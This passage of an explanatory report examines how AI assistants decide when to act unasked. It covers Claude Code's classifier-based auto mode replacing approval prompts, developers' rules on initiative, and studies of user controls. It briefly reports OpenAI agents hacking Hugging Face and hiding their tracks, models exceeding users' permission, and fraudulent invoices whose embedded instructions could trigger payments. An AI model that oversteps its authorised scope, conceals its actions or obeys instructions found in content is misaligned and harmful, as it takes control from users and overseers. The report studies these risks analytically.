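The comparison is weaker evidence of how any one person changes. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who used Claude that often may have been more willing to let it run from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that the old default also exaggerates the contrast, because every new user began with approval prompts and had to change a setting to turn them off.

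Most of Claude Code's work did not become more independent between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, although the longest turns, those in the top 0.1 per cent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

### The new default

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in Claude Code in March 2026 as an optional preview, replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model that reviews each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

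Less than five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in this mode. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

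Anthropic justified the change by how people had been using the prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of them, which the company takes as a sign that many were clicking without reading. By contrast, they rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented for approval. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Auto mode means more oversight for someone who had been bypassing every check.

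Anthropic also reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers also stopped fewer as a session went on, while the check's performance stayed the same. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unintended harm was more than twice as common with manual approval as in auto mode.

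These results have limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The real sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. People were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, though outside firms ran some of the other security tests.

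The evidence makes a good case that the automated check is safer than people who click through dozens of prompts. It doesn't show that the check is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence also doesn't cover a third option, asking less often but about more important things. People rejected 39 per cent of plans, so they evidently do read some requests.

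Auto mode is the default, and users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut or a menu. Anthropic did not change the setting for anyone who had chosen their own default, but it asked some people with a different default, once, whether they wanted to switch to it. Administrators can set the mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off, and can add rules that forbid particular actions even when a user requests them.

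### Drift, trust, better models or fatigue

The 97 per cent approval rate alone doesn't show whether users approve actions because the assistant has earned their trust or because they are tired of reviewing. Suppose three in every hundred proposed actions are bad. A careful reviewer who rejects those three and a careless reviewer who rejects three at random would both approve 97, but the careless one would let nearly all the bad actions through.

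The experiment with paid testers favours fatigue over well-founded trust as the explanation, at least for those testers. People who trusted the agent for good reason should still have stopped a clearly dangerous command when they read it, but most testers did not. However, habit could form quickly in such a study, and developers protecting their own work may read more carefully.

The case for earned trust is stronger where someone has checked the agent's record. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that the team began with human review of every code change, then dropped it for certain files after finding that automated review caught every issue there. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests that the automated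 reviewer must pass. People still review critical changes. The team deliberately reduced oversight based on a measurement that few individual users could make for themselves.

In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If these users are also the best placed to spot mistakes, they are probably delegating because they judge it sensible rather than because they are careless.

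Wu mostly credits better models. She used to read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no, but has delegated more with each new generation of models. Shihipar could hardly remember approving actions by hand. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The success rate is less reliable than the intervention count because Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

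However, Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever it released a model, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, and thousands of users finding out at different times would also produce a steady rise.

These changes are not drift if the word strictly means a fall in the action threshold that nobody chose. Users turned on auto-approval themselves, and Anthropic announced the new default and gave its reasons. But the sequence resembles the last step in the argument about drift, in which a company sees what people accept and makes it the setting for everyone.

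Anthropic, however, concluded that people's approvals had stopped meaning much, and replaced them with a check that isn't subject to fatigue. This is nearly the opposite of what the argument about drift predicts, which is that a company will mistake a lack of objection for consent. The agent asks less in both cases, but a company that reasons as Anthropic did at least has a reason to test whether the replacement works, unlike one that simply counts approvals.

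All of these explanations can also be true of the same person. A developer might stop reading prompts out of fatigue in her first month, find that little goes wrong because the model is good, and so come to trust it. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, and sometimes test whether they still notice a bad action, to separate the explanations. The new default will make future usage figures harder to interpret, because sessions in auto mode will include everyone who never opened the settings.

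### Acting within a task and starting one

A Claude Code user has usually typed a request before the agent does anything. Auto mode changes how often the agent stops to ask while pursuing the user's goal. Similarly, the dentist's patient might tell her assistant to sort out Thursday's clash and let it email the surgery without showing her each draft. Her willingness to do that would not show whether she wanted the assistant to bring up the clash unprompted.

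Selective feedback also affects offering help and asking permission differently. Nobody reports the help a system failed to give, so the system tends to offer help less often. When an agent is already at work, users can see its needless questions, but a question it should have asked comes to light only if something goes wrong. The agent therefore tends to act without asking more often.

Wu's account of how her team uses complaints illustrates this pressure. People dislike it when Claude Code finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue, so the team is building tests to catch that behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, since the user already asked for all five parts. But a team that worked only from complaints would hear far more often about needless questions than about questions the assistant should have asked and didn't.

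Anthropic also pushes in the other direction by training Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous. In the February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Still, an agent can ask for permission less often while continuing to ask what the user wants, and only the second kind of question has to be answered by the user.

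Some lessons do carry over to assistants that start the help. People stop reading a question that arrives dozens of times a day, so an approval step will not protect the dentist's patient if her assistant asks about every trivial email. Users reject plans and single actions at different rates, which suggests that she would pay more attention to one question about how to rearrange her Thursday. A default can also spread quickly from one product to others. Anthropic's published data supporting auto mode cover only Claude Code, but the October change covers most Claude apps.

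That is a bigger step than it may seem, because developers can run code and see whether it works. Anthropic noted in February that people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Most of an agent's changes to code are also easy to reverse. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible, but its example of one was sending an email to a customer, and personal assistants send a lot of email.

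Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's Slack channels, is the closest the Claude Code team comes to offering help without a fresh request. Wu describes it as "proactive instead of reactive". A team can tell it once to watch for bug reports, write a fix for each and alert the engineer who last worked on that code, and it will keep doing so for as long as the channel exists. An internal version now produces 65 per cent of the code changes that Anthropic's product engineers adopt, although that total includes work people asked for directly. Even the bug fixes follow a standing instruction, so people still make the request, but earlier, and they know what will trigger the agent.

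Anthropic's February sample also included agents that monitored email and alerted people to urgent business messages, and others that sent meeting reminders. Both kinds scored above 7 out of 10 for autonomy and below 2 for risk. Developers were therefore already building assistants that act first, but one sample cannot show whether these were becoming more common. Finding out whether personal agents such as Muse or Duet are moving in that direction would require their makers to publish how often the agents write first and how the same users respond over several months.

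### What high ratings do and don't show

Anthropic's other large body of evidence concerns people who ask Claude for advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to disempower the user. A conversation had this potential if it could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

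Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Severe cases of handing over decisions or actions appeared in about 1 in 6,000, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 per cent of those about software development, so evidence from coding agents is of little use for studying this problem.

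The high approval ratings described earlier for such conversations came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Ratings fell when users regretted acting on the advice, but users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

This supports the worry that training an assistant on users' approval, without other safeguards, could make it take over more than they would want on reflection. Ratings can correct harmful behavior when the user notices the harm in time to report it, but they may reward that behavior when she doesn't.

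The study does not show that this has happened, and its test of a preference model found no strong push in that direction. People rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which would make them harder to dismiss as a passing mistake.

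The ratings also concern only help that users requested. Users typically asked Claude what to do, what to write or whether they were in the wrong, and Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily while Claude obliged. Someone who welcomes a verdict on her marriage when she asks for one might be furious to get it unprompted. To support the first step of the argument about drift, researchers would have to find the same pattern in conversations the assistant started.

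The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. A shift toward personal topics explains only part of the rise, since the rate also increased within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was newer models, different users or people becoming more comfortable asking for advice. If people had become more comfortable asking, they were handing more over to assistants but still starting the exchanges themselves.

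### Microsoft's partial retreat

Microsoft spent much of 2026 removing some of the AI features it had added to Windows. In March, it promised in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points" (places where people can open its AI assistant), starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. It also promised fewer notifications and quieter default settings for widgets, the small panels that show news and weather. In July, Microsoft reported in *Windows quality* (2026) that testers already had some of these changes and that other users would start to get them in the autumn.

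Much of this change involved buttons, which do nothing until someone clicks them, so it is less of a move away from acting first than it looks. The clearest reductions in system-initiated help were smaller.

| Feature | Who starts the help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot suggestions in Windows notifications | System | Abandoned before release |
| "Wrap up your day" prompt in Outlook | System | Appeared by August 2026; reported as being withdrawn in October |
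| Copilot button in Photos | User | Removed |
| AI writing tools in Notepad | User | Renamed and kept |
| Eight Copilot actions in the right-click menu | User | Due to leave the menu from mid-November 2026 |

In 2024 Microsoft previewed a notification feature that would have let Copilot make suggestions unprompted, but it has since dropped the feature, according to Kundu's *Microsoft is backing away from putting Copilot everywhere in Windows 11*, which cites the news site Windows Central. The reported reason was the backlash against Recall, a feature that saves snapshots of a user's screen. People objected to Recall mainly over privacy and security, so the decision is only weak evidence that they dislike unrequested suggestions. Other Copilot features shown in 2024 did reach Windows, but without the Copilot name or the ability to act on their own.

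The Outlook prompt is a better example. It offered to summarise the day's email and plan for tomorrow, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft found another way to force Copilot on you in Outlook* (2026) describes it appearing in personal accounts whose owners had not asked for it. By October, Centrum.cz's *Microsoft zahájil další fází vymetání Copilota z Windows 11*, a Czech report on the cutbacks, listed it among the features Microsoft was withdrawing. The prompt only offered help, and a similar summary is the main attraction of Claude Duet's morning briefing, but Duet's users joined a waitlist to get it.

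Several of the other cuts were smaller than they seemed. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026) calls the change to Notepad "really just a rename". The eight right-click actions summarise, compare or explain files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. People can still reach them through "Ask Copilot" in the same menu, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features*.

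Microsoft's retreat and Anthropic's new default both responded to people who were tired of prompts. Microsoft's users objected to offers of help, while Claude Code's users had stopped reading requests for permission. Removing an offer of help means the assistant does less, but removing permission requests lets the agent do more on its own. A company that counted only interruptions would record the same improvement in both cases.

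Microsoft is not cutting back everywhere. In a notice to administrators, last updated in late October, Microsoft (2026) says that the Copilot button in the older version of Outlook will move to a more accessible place and gain "AI-powered contextual recommendations" from mid-November. If these appear before the user clicks, Outlook will have a new kind of unrequested help within weeks of another kind being removed.

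## What AI developers' written rules say about acting unasked

Microsoft's product teams decide whether Outlook shows recommendations before anyone clicks. Once an assistant is running, its behaviour also depends on how its developer trained the underlying model. Three developers have published documents describing the behaviour they want from their models: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a draft released in September 2026. Much of their content covers other matters, such as weapons and honesty, but each limits what a model may do on its own initiative.

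Suppose someone asks her AI assistant only to summarise her inbox. One message is an electricity bill for $80, due on Friday, and the inbox has no receipt for it. The assistant could tell her about the bill, offer to pay it, or pay it. The answers below come from applying each company's general rules to this invented example, and the companies might apply them differently.

### Judgement and fixed limits

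Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies mostly on judgement. Anthropic prefers to train good values and explain its reasons, because strict rules often fail in unforeseen situations. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and favours them where mistakes would be severe. It also treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback, so keeping quiet about everything outside its instructions would not by itself make Claude safe.

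Microsoft's draft sets firmer limits on initiative. A model must stay within its authorised scope and must not initiate goals independently, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). If it can finish a task only by breaking a rule in the code, it should fail the task, Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports. Microsoft commits to useful and safe systems "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*.

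OpenAI expects its agents to use some initiative within a task. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions leave gaps, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec adds that the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025).

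### Telling her about the bill

A good summary would include a bill due on Friday, so mentioning the bill hardly counts as acting unasked. Pointing out that it seems to be unpaid goes a little further, because the assistant has to look for a receipt, which the user did not ask it to do.

Anthropic gives a similar example from programming. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, someone who wants a summary of her inbox probably also wants to avoid a late fee, so Claude should tell her about the bill.

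Anthropic also limits how far operators, its term for companies that build products on Claude, can stop Claude from volunteering such information. An operator can narrow what Claude does, but Claude should not obey an instruction to withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests. A company that earned money from late fees could therefore stop Claude from paying bills in its email app, but could not have Claude hide the bills from users. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should by default give basic safety information whatever the operator's instructions. This would apply to the patient with interacting medicines if the combination could kill her.

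Under Microsoft's draft, the assistant could report what it found in the inbox. Help Net Security describes a principle of minimum privilege, under which a model uses only the access it needs for the authorised task. A summary doesn't require her bank records, so the assistant should not open her account to check whether she has paid, even if she connected it for another purpose. It could say that it found a bill but no receipt. That wording would also suit OpenAI, which lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes.

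### Offering to pay it

An offer takes some of her attention but doesn't spend her money. Anthropic's rule about bugs allows one, since Claude can point out a problem and ask whether she wants it fixed. But Anthropic also considers it a fault if Claude checks in or asks clarifying questions more than a simple task requires. One offer at the end of the summary seems reasonable, but a separate offer for every invitation, newsletter and invoice would be excessive.

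OpenAI's advice about assumptions is useful for deciding what the assistant should ask. Before paying, it would need to know whether she still owes the money, whether she wants to pay now, and which account to use. It can write the summary without these answers, so it has no reason to hold the summary back.

Microsoft's draft is harder to apply here. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) reports that models should not create their own goals or widen a task beyond what the user or operator has authorised. On a strict reading, an assistant that proposes a payment has introduced a goal the user never set, but on a looser one, she sets the goal when she says yes. The looser reading fits Microsoft's purpose better because she still makes the decision, and the strict one would rule out most useful suggestions.

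Microsoft also asked the public whether a model should respect a user's boundaries, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. The answer would matter, for example, to a user who has told her assistant to stop bringing up money.

### Paying it

Under all three sets of rules, a request for a summary does not justify paying the bill. She may have left it unpaid because she disputes the meter reading, or her partner may have paid it by phone. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions in their own lives and not to interpret requests too liberally. Under OpenAI's rules, the payment would be a large side effect based on several untested assumptions. Under Microsoft's, it would be outside the authorised task.

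Horvitz's rule for weighing benefit against harm usually gives the same answer, but for a different reason. Suppose paying the bill saves her a $10 late fee if she wants it paid, and costs her $80 if she doesn't. The assistant should pay only if the probability that she wants the bill paid is above 80/(10 + 80), or about 89 per cent. If an unwanted mention of the bill is as bad for her as losing ten cents, the assistant should tell her about it whenever that probability is above about 1 per cent.

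Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant that was 95 per cent sure she wanted the payment made would therefore pay. Under Microsoft's draft and Tang and colleagues' model, it would not, because it lacks her permission. This fixed limit blocks a payment that 19 out of 20 people in her position would have welcomed, but it lets her know in advance that asking for a summary will never move her money. Anthropic gives this predictability as its reason for preferring rules where mistakes are severe.

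The bill itself may include a demand for immediate payment. The three companies take similar positions on such instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside an email as information, not as commands. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that, under Microsoft's draft, files, web pages and the output of other AI systems carry no authority by default. OpenAI warns that malicious instructions hidden in a website can mislead an assistant. Without a rule against automatically obeying such instructions, a fraudster could trigger a payment just by sending an invoice.

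| The assistant could | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her | Yes, with any uncertainty made clear | Yes, as with an extra bug | Yes, but without opening her bank account to check |
| Offer to pay | Yes, and ask about anything it would have to assume | Yes, if it doesn't make too many offers | Probably, unless an offer counts as initiating a goal |
| Pay | No | No | No, however sure it is that she would agree |

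If an assistant paid anyway, it should not necessarily try to reverse the payment. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that one of Microsoft's planned tests checks whether a model that has to stop a file transfer does so without undoing the completed part on its own. She has not asked for a cancellation either, and it could leave her with a bank charge as well as the late fee. The assistant should tell her what happened and let her decide whether to cancel.

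### Standing permission and reliance

She might answer the offer with "yes, and pay it every month from now on". Later payments would then be system-initiated but authorised. Hennis reports that Microsoft's draft would still require a model to tell people about lasting operations before they run, and would require autonomous work to have an agreed stopping point, after which it cannot continue or restart without new authorisation. If she agreed to payments until the end of the year, the assistant would have to ask again before paying in January. Asking again is a small nuisance, but it prevents a permission she has forgotten from lasting indefinitely.

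If the assistant pays her bills regularly, she will also come to rely on it. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. Similarly, few people would want to practise paying electricity bills. But if she has said she wants to get better at managing her money, Claude should consider that goal before it takes over the payments. Anthropic also does not want Claude to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest.

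People also approve requests out of fatigue, so asking her once a year whether she still wants the arrangement would show what she endorses on reflection better than twelve quick approvals would.

Microsoft likewise wants its models to discourage excessive dependence, and InfoCom describes a planned test of whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Using her savings to settle a disputed debt might be such a decision, unlike paying an electricity bill. The model would then have to decline even though she had asked, so the limit concerns how much people delegate as well as who starts the help. Anthropic also does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

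OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its service that does her no good. Under this commitment, it could send a bill reminder to save her a late fee but not to bring her back to the app, even if she taps on it every time.

### How far models follow the rules

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, and the models can fall short. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect it. According to Hennis, Microsoft describes its code as a "north star" rather than a guarantee of current performance.

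By early 2025, OpenAI had begun measuring how well its models followed its Model Spec. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that the company used AI-generated prompts, reviewed by experts, that covered routine and difficult situations. Its models followed the Model Spec better than those of May 2024, though OpenAI acknowledged room for improvement. These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

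Compliance with written rules can fail badly. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform, and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters. Digital Trends notes that nobody had asked them to. A single incident can't show how often an assistant would overstep in someone's inbox.

In Pei and colleagues' tests, models often stepped in too early or exceeded the user's permission, which is closer to the case of the bill. Their annotators judged whether a response suited the situation, not whether it followed a developer's document. A model could fully follow its developer's rules and still annoy the person it was helping.

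Microsoft had not used its draft in training when it published it, so the behavior of current models cannot be attributed to the draft. The company opened a six-week consultation, planned a revised version for later in 2026, and expects that version to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would train its models on the code after the consultation.

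Microsoft is also preparing evaluations of 15 behaviours, including support for human autonomy. InfoCom reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations Microsoft produced with one of its own models. Such conversations can show whether a model writes that it would leave the bill alone, but not whether it would do so with a working payment tool. A more direct test would give the model an inbox, the tool and a request for a summary, then count how often it mentioned the bill, offered to pay it and paid it. Some of the test inboxes should contain fake bills or bills the user had already paid, so that a model could not score well by treating every invoice as a debt.

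### What product teams still decide

A model can detect a bill only when it is running. The product team decides whether the assistant reads the inbox only on request or every hour, how many notifications it may send in a day, and whether it is on by default. Anthropic lets operators adjust or restrict Claude's default behaviour and decide how far users can change it, so an app could use Claude to send one summary a week or to interrupt people whenever a bill arrives.

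Microsoft's draft gives operators similar power, despite its rule against models initiating goals. A model may pursue a goal that either the user or the operator has authorised. An email company could therefore instruct the model to look for unpaid bills in every customer's inbox each morning, even if no customer had asked for this. A person must still choose the goal, but that person may work for the operator, as a product manager does, rather than be the user. Operators' policies also rank above users' preferences, so a customer who wanted fewer reminders might have to rely on the operator to provide a setting for that.

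The code also applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models. Hennis notes that it does not cover other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them, so two Microsoft products could handle the same unpaid bill differently. If a product runs on another company's model, that company's rules shape how the model responds to the bill, but Microsoft still decides how often the product checks for one.

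## Triggers, modes and defaults that users can adjust

A company can let users decide how often its product looks for unpaid bills. Some controls set when the assistant may start, and others set how much it may do after that.

### Controls over when help starts

An assistant that starts only when the user presses a help button can't interrupt her, but she has to notice that she needs help and remember that the button exists. Products that offer help unprompted still need a help button, because they will sometimes misjudge when she wants help and fail to offer it.

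With a schedule, the dentist's patient doesn't have to remember to ask for help. She tells the assistant once to compare her inbox and calendar at seven every morning. Tang and colleagues don't count a timer that the user sets in advance as proactive help, since the user has already decided when the system will act. The drawback is that messages wait to be read. If emails arrive evenly around the clock, the average wait is 12 hours with a daily check and 6 hours with a twice-daily one. That is soon enough to catch a clash two days away, but not if the dentist cancels a same-day appointment at noon.

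An idle-time trigger starts help after a pause. In Luo and colleagues' puzzles, the pause was ten seconds without a move, and people seemed to like the AI no less with a timer than with a button. The trigger reaches people who are stuck and don't think to ask, but the user has to guess in advance how long she pauses when she is only thinking. The right length depends on the task. Ten seconds without touching an email doesn't suggest that she needs help, but two days without a reply might mean she has forgotten it.

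When people keep browsing without pausing, a system can decide when to offer help by counting their activity instead of timing their pauses. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an AI for content feeds that intervenes only after the user has scrolled past about 20 items. It then makes an observation, such as that 70 per cent of the user's feed is about food, and offers options that change nothing until the user picks one. Participants rated the acceptability of its initiative 5.61 out of 7. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of people using a user-initiated chat (p = 0.51). In preliminary research, two people said a more proactive version felt like someone looking over their shoulder. The designers set the 20-item threshold themselves, but they could have let users adjust it.

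A waiting period keeps the assistant quiet for a while after each intervention. A half-hour period limits it to about 16 interruptions in an eight-hour day, however much it finds. The closest evidence comes from a study by Chen and colleagues, in which programmers preferred occasional suggestions to frequent ones. But a trivial message can block an important one. If the assistant mentions a newsletter at 9:00, it has to hold back the dentist's cancellation at 9:05. The user could exempt a few subjects from the waiting period, and the assistant could save everything else and deliver it together.

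Tang and colleagues propose giving an assistant a budget for interruptions. With a budget of five a day, it could interrupt twice in ten minutes if both messages mattered, but it would then have only three left for the rest of the day. They have not tested this with users.

### Controls over how far help goes

Users can also choose whether the assistant should stay silent, ask first or help directly. If it asks first, they avoid help based on a wrong guess, but they have to answer every time. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* gives the example of Satori, an assistant that watches through a camera. Its guidance could go wrong when the wearer did something out of view, but frequent requests for confirmation interrupted the task. The survey recommends letting people change the level of help as they go, so they can have detailed guidance while learning, occasional reminders later, and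 none for an hour if they want to concentrate.

Users can set different limits for different topics or stakes. Xuan and colleagues give the example "Always ask before purchases over $50." Ordinary software can enforce this rule because a price is a number. But an assistant could make ten $49 purchases, spending $490 without asking, so the user would also need a daily limit.

When a rule's condition is harder to measure, the system has to judge whether the rule applies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a design in which the user specifies in advance when the agent needs her approval, for instance whenever it reaches a login screen. An agent told more generally to ask before "consequential" actions may fail to recognise them. One of the agents in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) has the same weakness. It sent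 messages by itself but asked for approval when it detected potentially sensitive information, so it would not ask about anything it failed to detect.

Tang and colleagues suggest sorting permissions by type of action: reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders, and making irreversible commitments. The dentist's patient might allow the first three and require approval for the last two. The software can easily detect that it is about to send an email, even if it cannot determine whether the email is sensitive.

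### The SpotMe study

Many products combine what an assistant can perceive and how far it can take part into a single setting for how proactive it should be. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) let people set the two separately. Their assistant, SpotMe, ran in a web browser while people explored public data on fatal police use of force in the United States.

The researchers first had a person play the AI for 14 participants. Only 38 of the 70 unrequested interventions got a positive response. Many of the others were badly timed, should have been phrased as questions, or should not have been made. The researchers derived eight kinds of support from the successful interventions, ranging from help finding a chart to help interpreting a pattern.

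Every 15 seconds, SpotMe sent the previous 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model assessed how strong the evidence was, what help would add, and what harm silence or an unwanted intervention might do, much as Horvitz had proposed. It then chose whether to stay silent, ask, or help directly.

Users could switch off each channel of perception and turn off kinds of support they didn't want. They could also set a ceiling on SpotMe's participation. With the ceiling at "ask", SpotMe could ask or stay silent but not help directly. The software itself enforced these limits by removing material from disabled channels before it reached the model, then checking the model's decision against the user's settings.

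An Audit panel listed what SpotMe had detected, what help it had considered and why it had acted. It also listed selected moments when SpotMe had stayed silent, and why.

Sixteen people took part in sessions of about 90 minutes. They used SpotMe, then examined the Audit, then tried the controls, and finally chose the settings they would want on their own computers.

| Most that SpotMe could do | People who chose it | Of these, kept all three channels on |
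|---|---|---|
| Help directly | 7 | 5 |
| Ask first | 4 | 3 |
| Stay silent | 2 | 1 |
| Depends on the situation | 3 | 0 |

Four of the nine people who left every channel on restricted what SpotMe could do with the information. One wanted it to keep following her work silently so that she wouldn't have to explain the problem when she asked for help. She also wanted an exception for when she was completely misreading the data, but the controls gave her no way to set one.

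People who allowed direct help did not want it constantly. One said he would switch to "ask" if SpotMe kept "pinging" him. Another thought answering a question every time would be tedious, whereas he could ignore help he didn't need. Those who chose "ask" mostly wanted to finish their own thoughts first. Some people wanted more direct help when the subject was new to them.

Before they saw the Audit, three participants thought SpotMe was delayed or waiting for a question when it stayed silent. All 16 agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand the system, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7. The Audit also partly addresses selective feedback, because a user who can see a silence can object to it. One participant wanted a way to tell SpotMe "Don't stay silent next time." Another did not want his reaction to one message to change how SpotMe behaved later. Khan and colleagues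 therefore recommend that users judge a single decision and change the rule in separate steps.

Even with explanations, five people disagreed with a decision or part of its justification, and five could not tell how SpotMe had inferred their needs from what it had observed. An audit also cannot expose a need that both the system and the user overlooked.

The study shows that people can use these controls separately, but it doesn't show what they would choose after a month. Everyone started with all channels on and direct help allowed, so the most popular ceiling was also the default. Everyone saw the Audit before the controls, so Khan and colleagues cannot say whether seeing it changed people's choices.

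### Silent but still watching

A silenced assistant can collect as much data as one that talks. SpotMe sampled ten screenshots for every 30 seconds. At that rate, it would take about 9,600 in an eight-hour day, while also recording speech and clicks. Khan and colleagues' participants risked little because they were looking at public data on a researcher's computer, and the researchers cleared the material after each session. Their willingness to leave every channel on is weak evidence that they would leave them on while using their own inboxes.

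A silent mode can also hide the fact that the assistant is watching. The Muse user found out that the agent could read her Signal notifications when it reminded her to answer her sister. If it had stayed silent, she might never have known. A silent mode therefore needs a visible sign that the assistant is still watching and a separate switch to stop the watching. An audit log would help her, but somebody else could obtain that record of what she said and did.

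Other people in the room have no settings. One participant wanted SpotMe to ignore personal conversation if her husband came in, but she could only turn off speech entirely. Another said that without speech she would have to click and scroll more deliberately, which she found tiring to think about. A third highlighted text on purpose because he knew SpotMe tracked his clicks. Khan and colleagues call this effort to be understood "legibility work", and five of the 16 participants did it or expected to.

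### Who changes a default

Adjustable settings help only people who adjust them. UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) describes an informal survey in which several hundred Microsoft Word users sent in their settings files. Fewer than 5 per cent had changed any of the more than 150 settings, even though automatic saving was off by default.

People do not always keep the default. *Opting out of Retirement Plan Default Settings* analysed records of more than 100,000 newly hired employees in 206 retirement plans with automatic enrolment. Within a few years, 59 per cent had chosen a contribution rate or investments that differed from the default. They had money at stake and years to act, which may explain the contrast with Word users. People may also keep a default because they don't know about the setting, can't find it or don't understand it, so the share who keep it does not measure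 how many approve of it.

A company can make unrequested help opt-in (off until the user turns it on) or opt-out (on until the user turns it off). Auto mode in Claude Code, for example, is now opt-out on several plans. The company can also require users to choose on or off before they can finish setting up the assistant.

Suppose a share *s* of users would prefer something other than the default, and a fraction *m* of them never change it. The share who end up with the wrong setting is *s* × *m*. If users must choose, a share *e* will get the wrong setting because they misjudge what they want or click carelessly. A required choice therefore leaves fewer users with the wrong setting when *e* is smaller than *s* × *m*. In the following illustration, *m* is 90 per cent and *e* is 20 per cent.

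| Users who would prefer something other than the default | Wrong setting with a default | Wrong setting with a required choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% |

Requiring users to choose a setting works well when people disagree, such as about whether the assistant may message them first. A default is better when nearly everyone agrees, for instance that the assistant should ask before spending their money. Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge when they want help, which is a reason not to assume that users will rarely choose the wrong setting.

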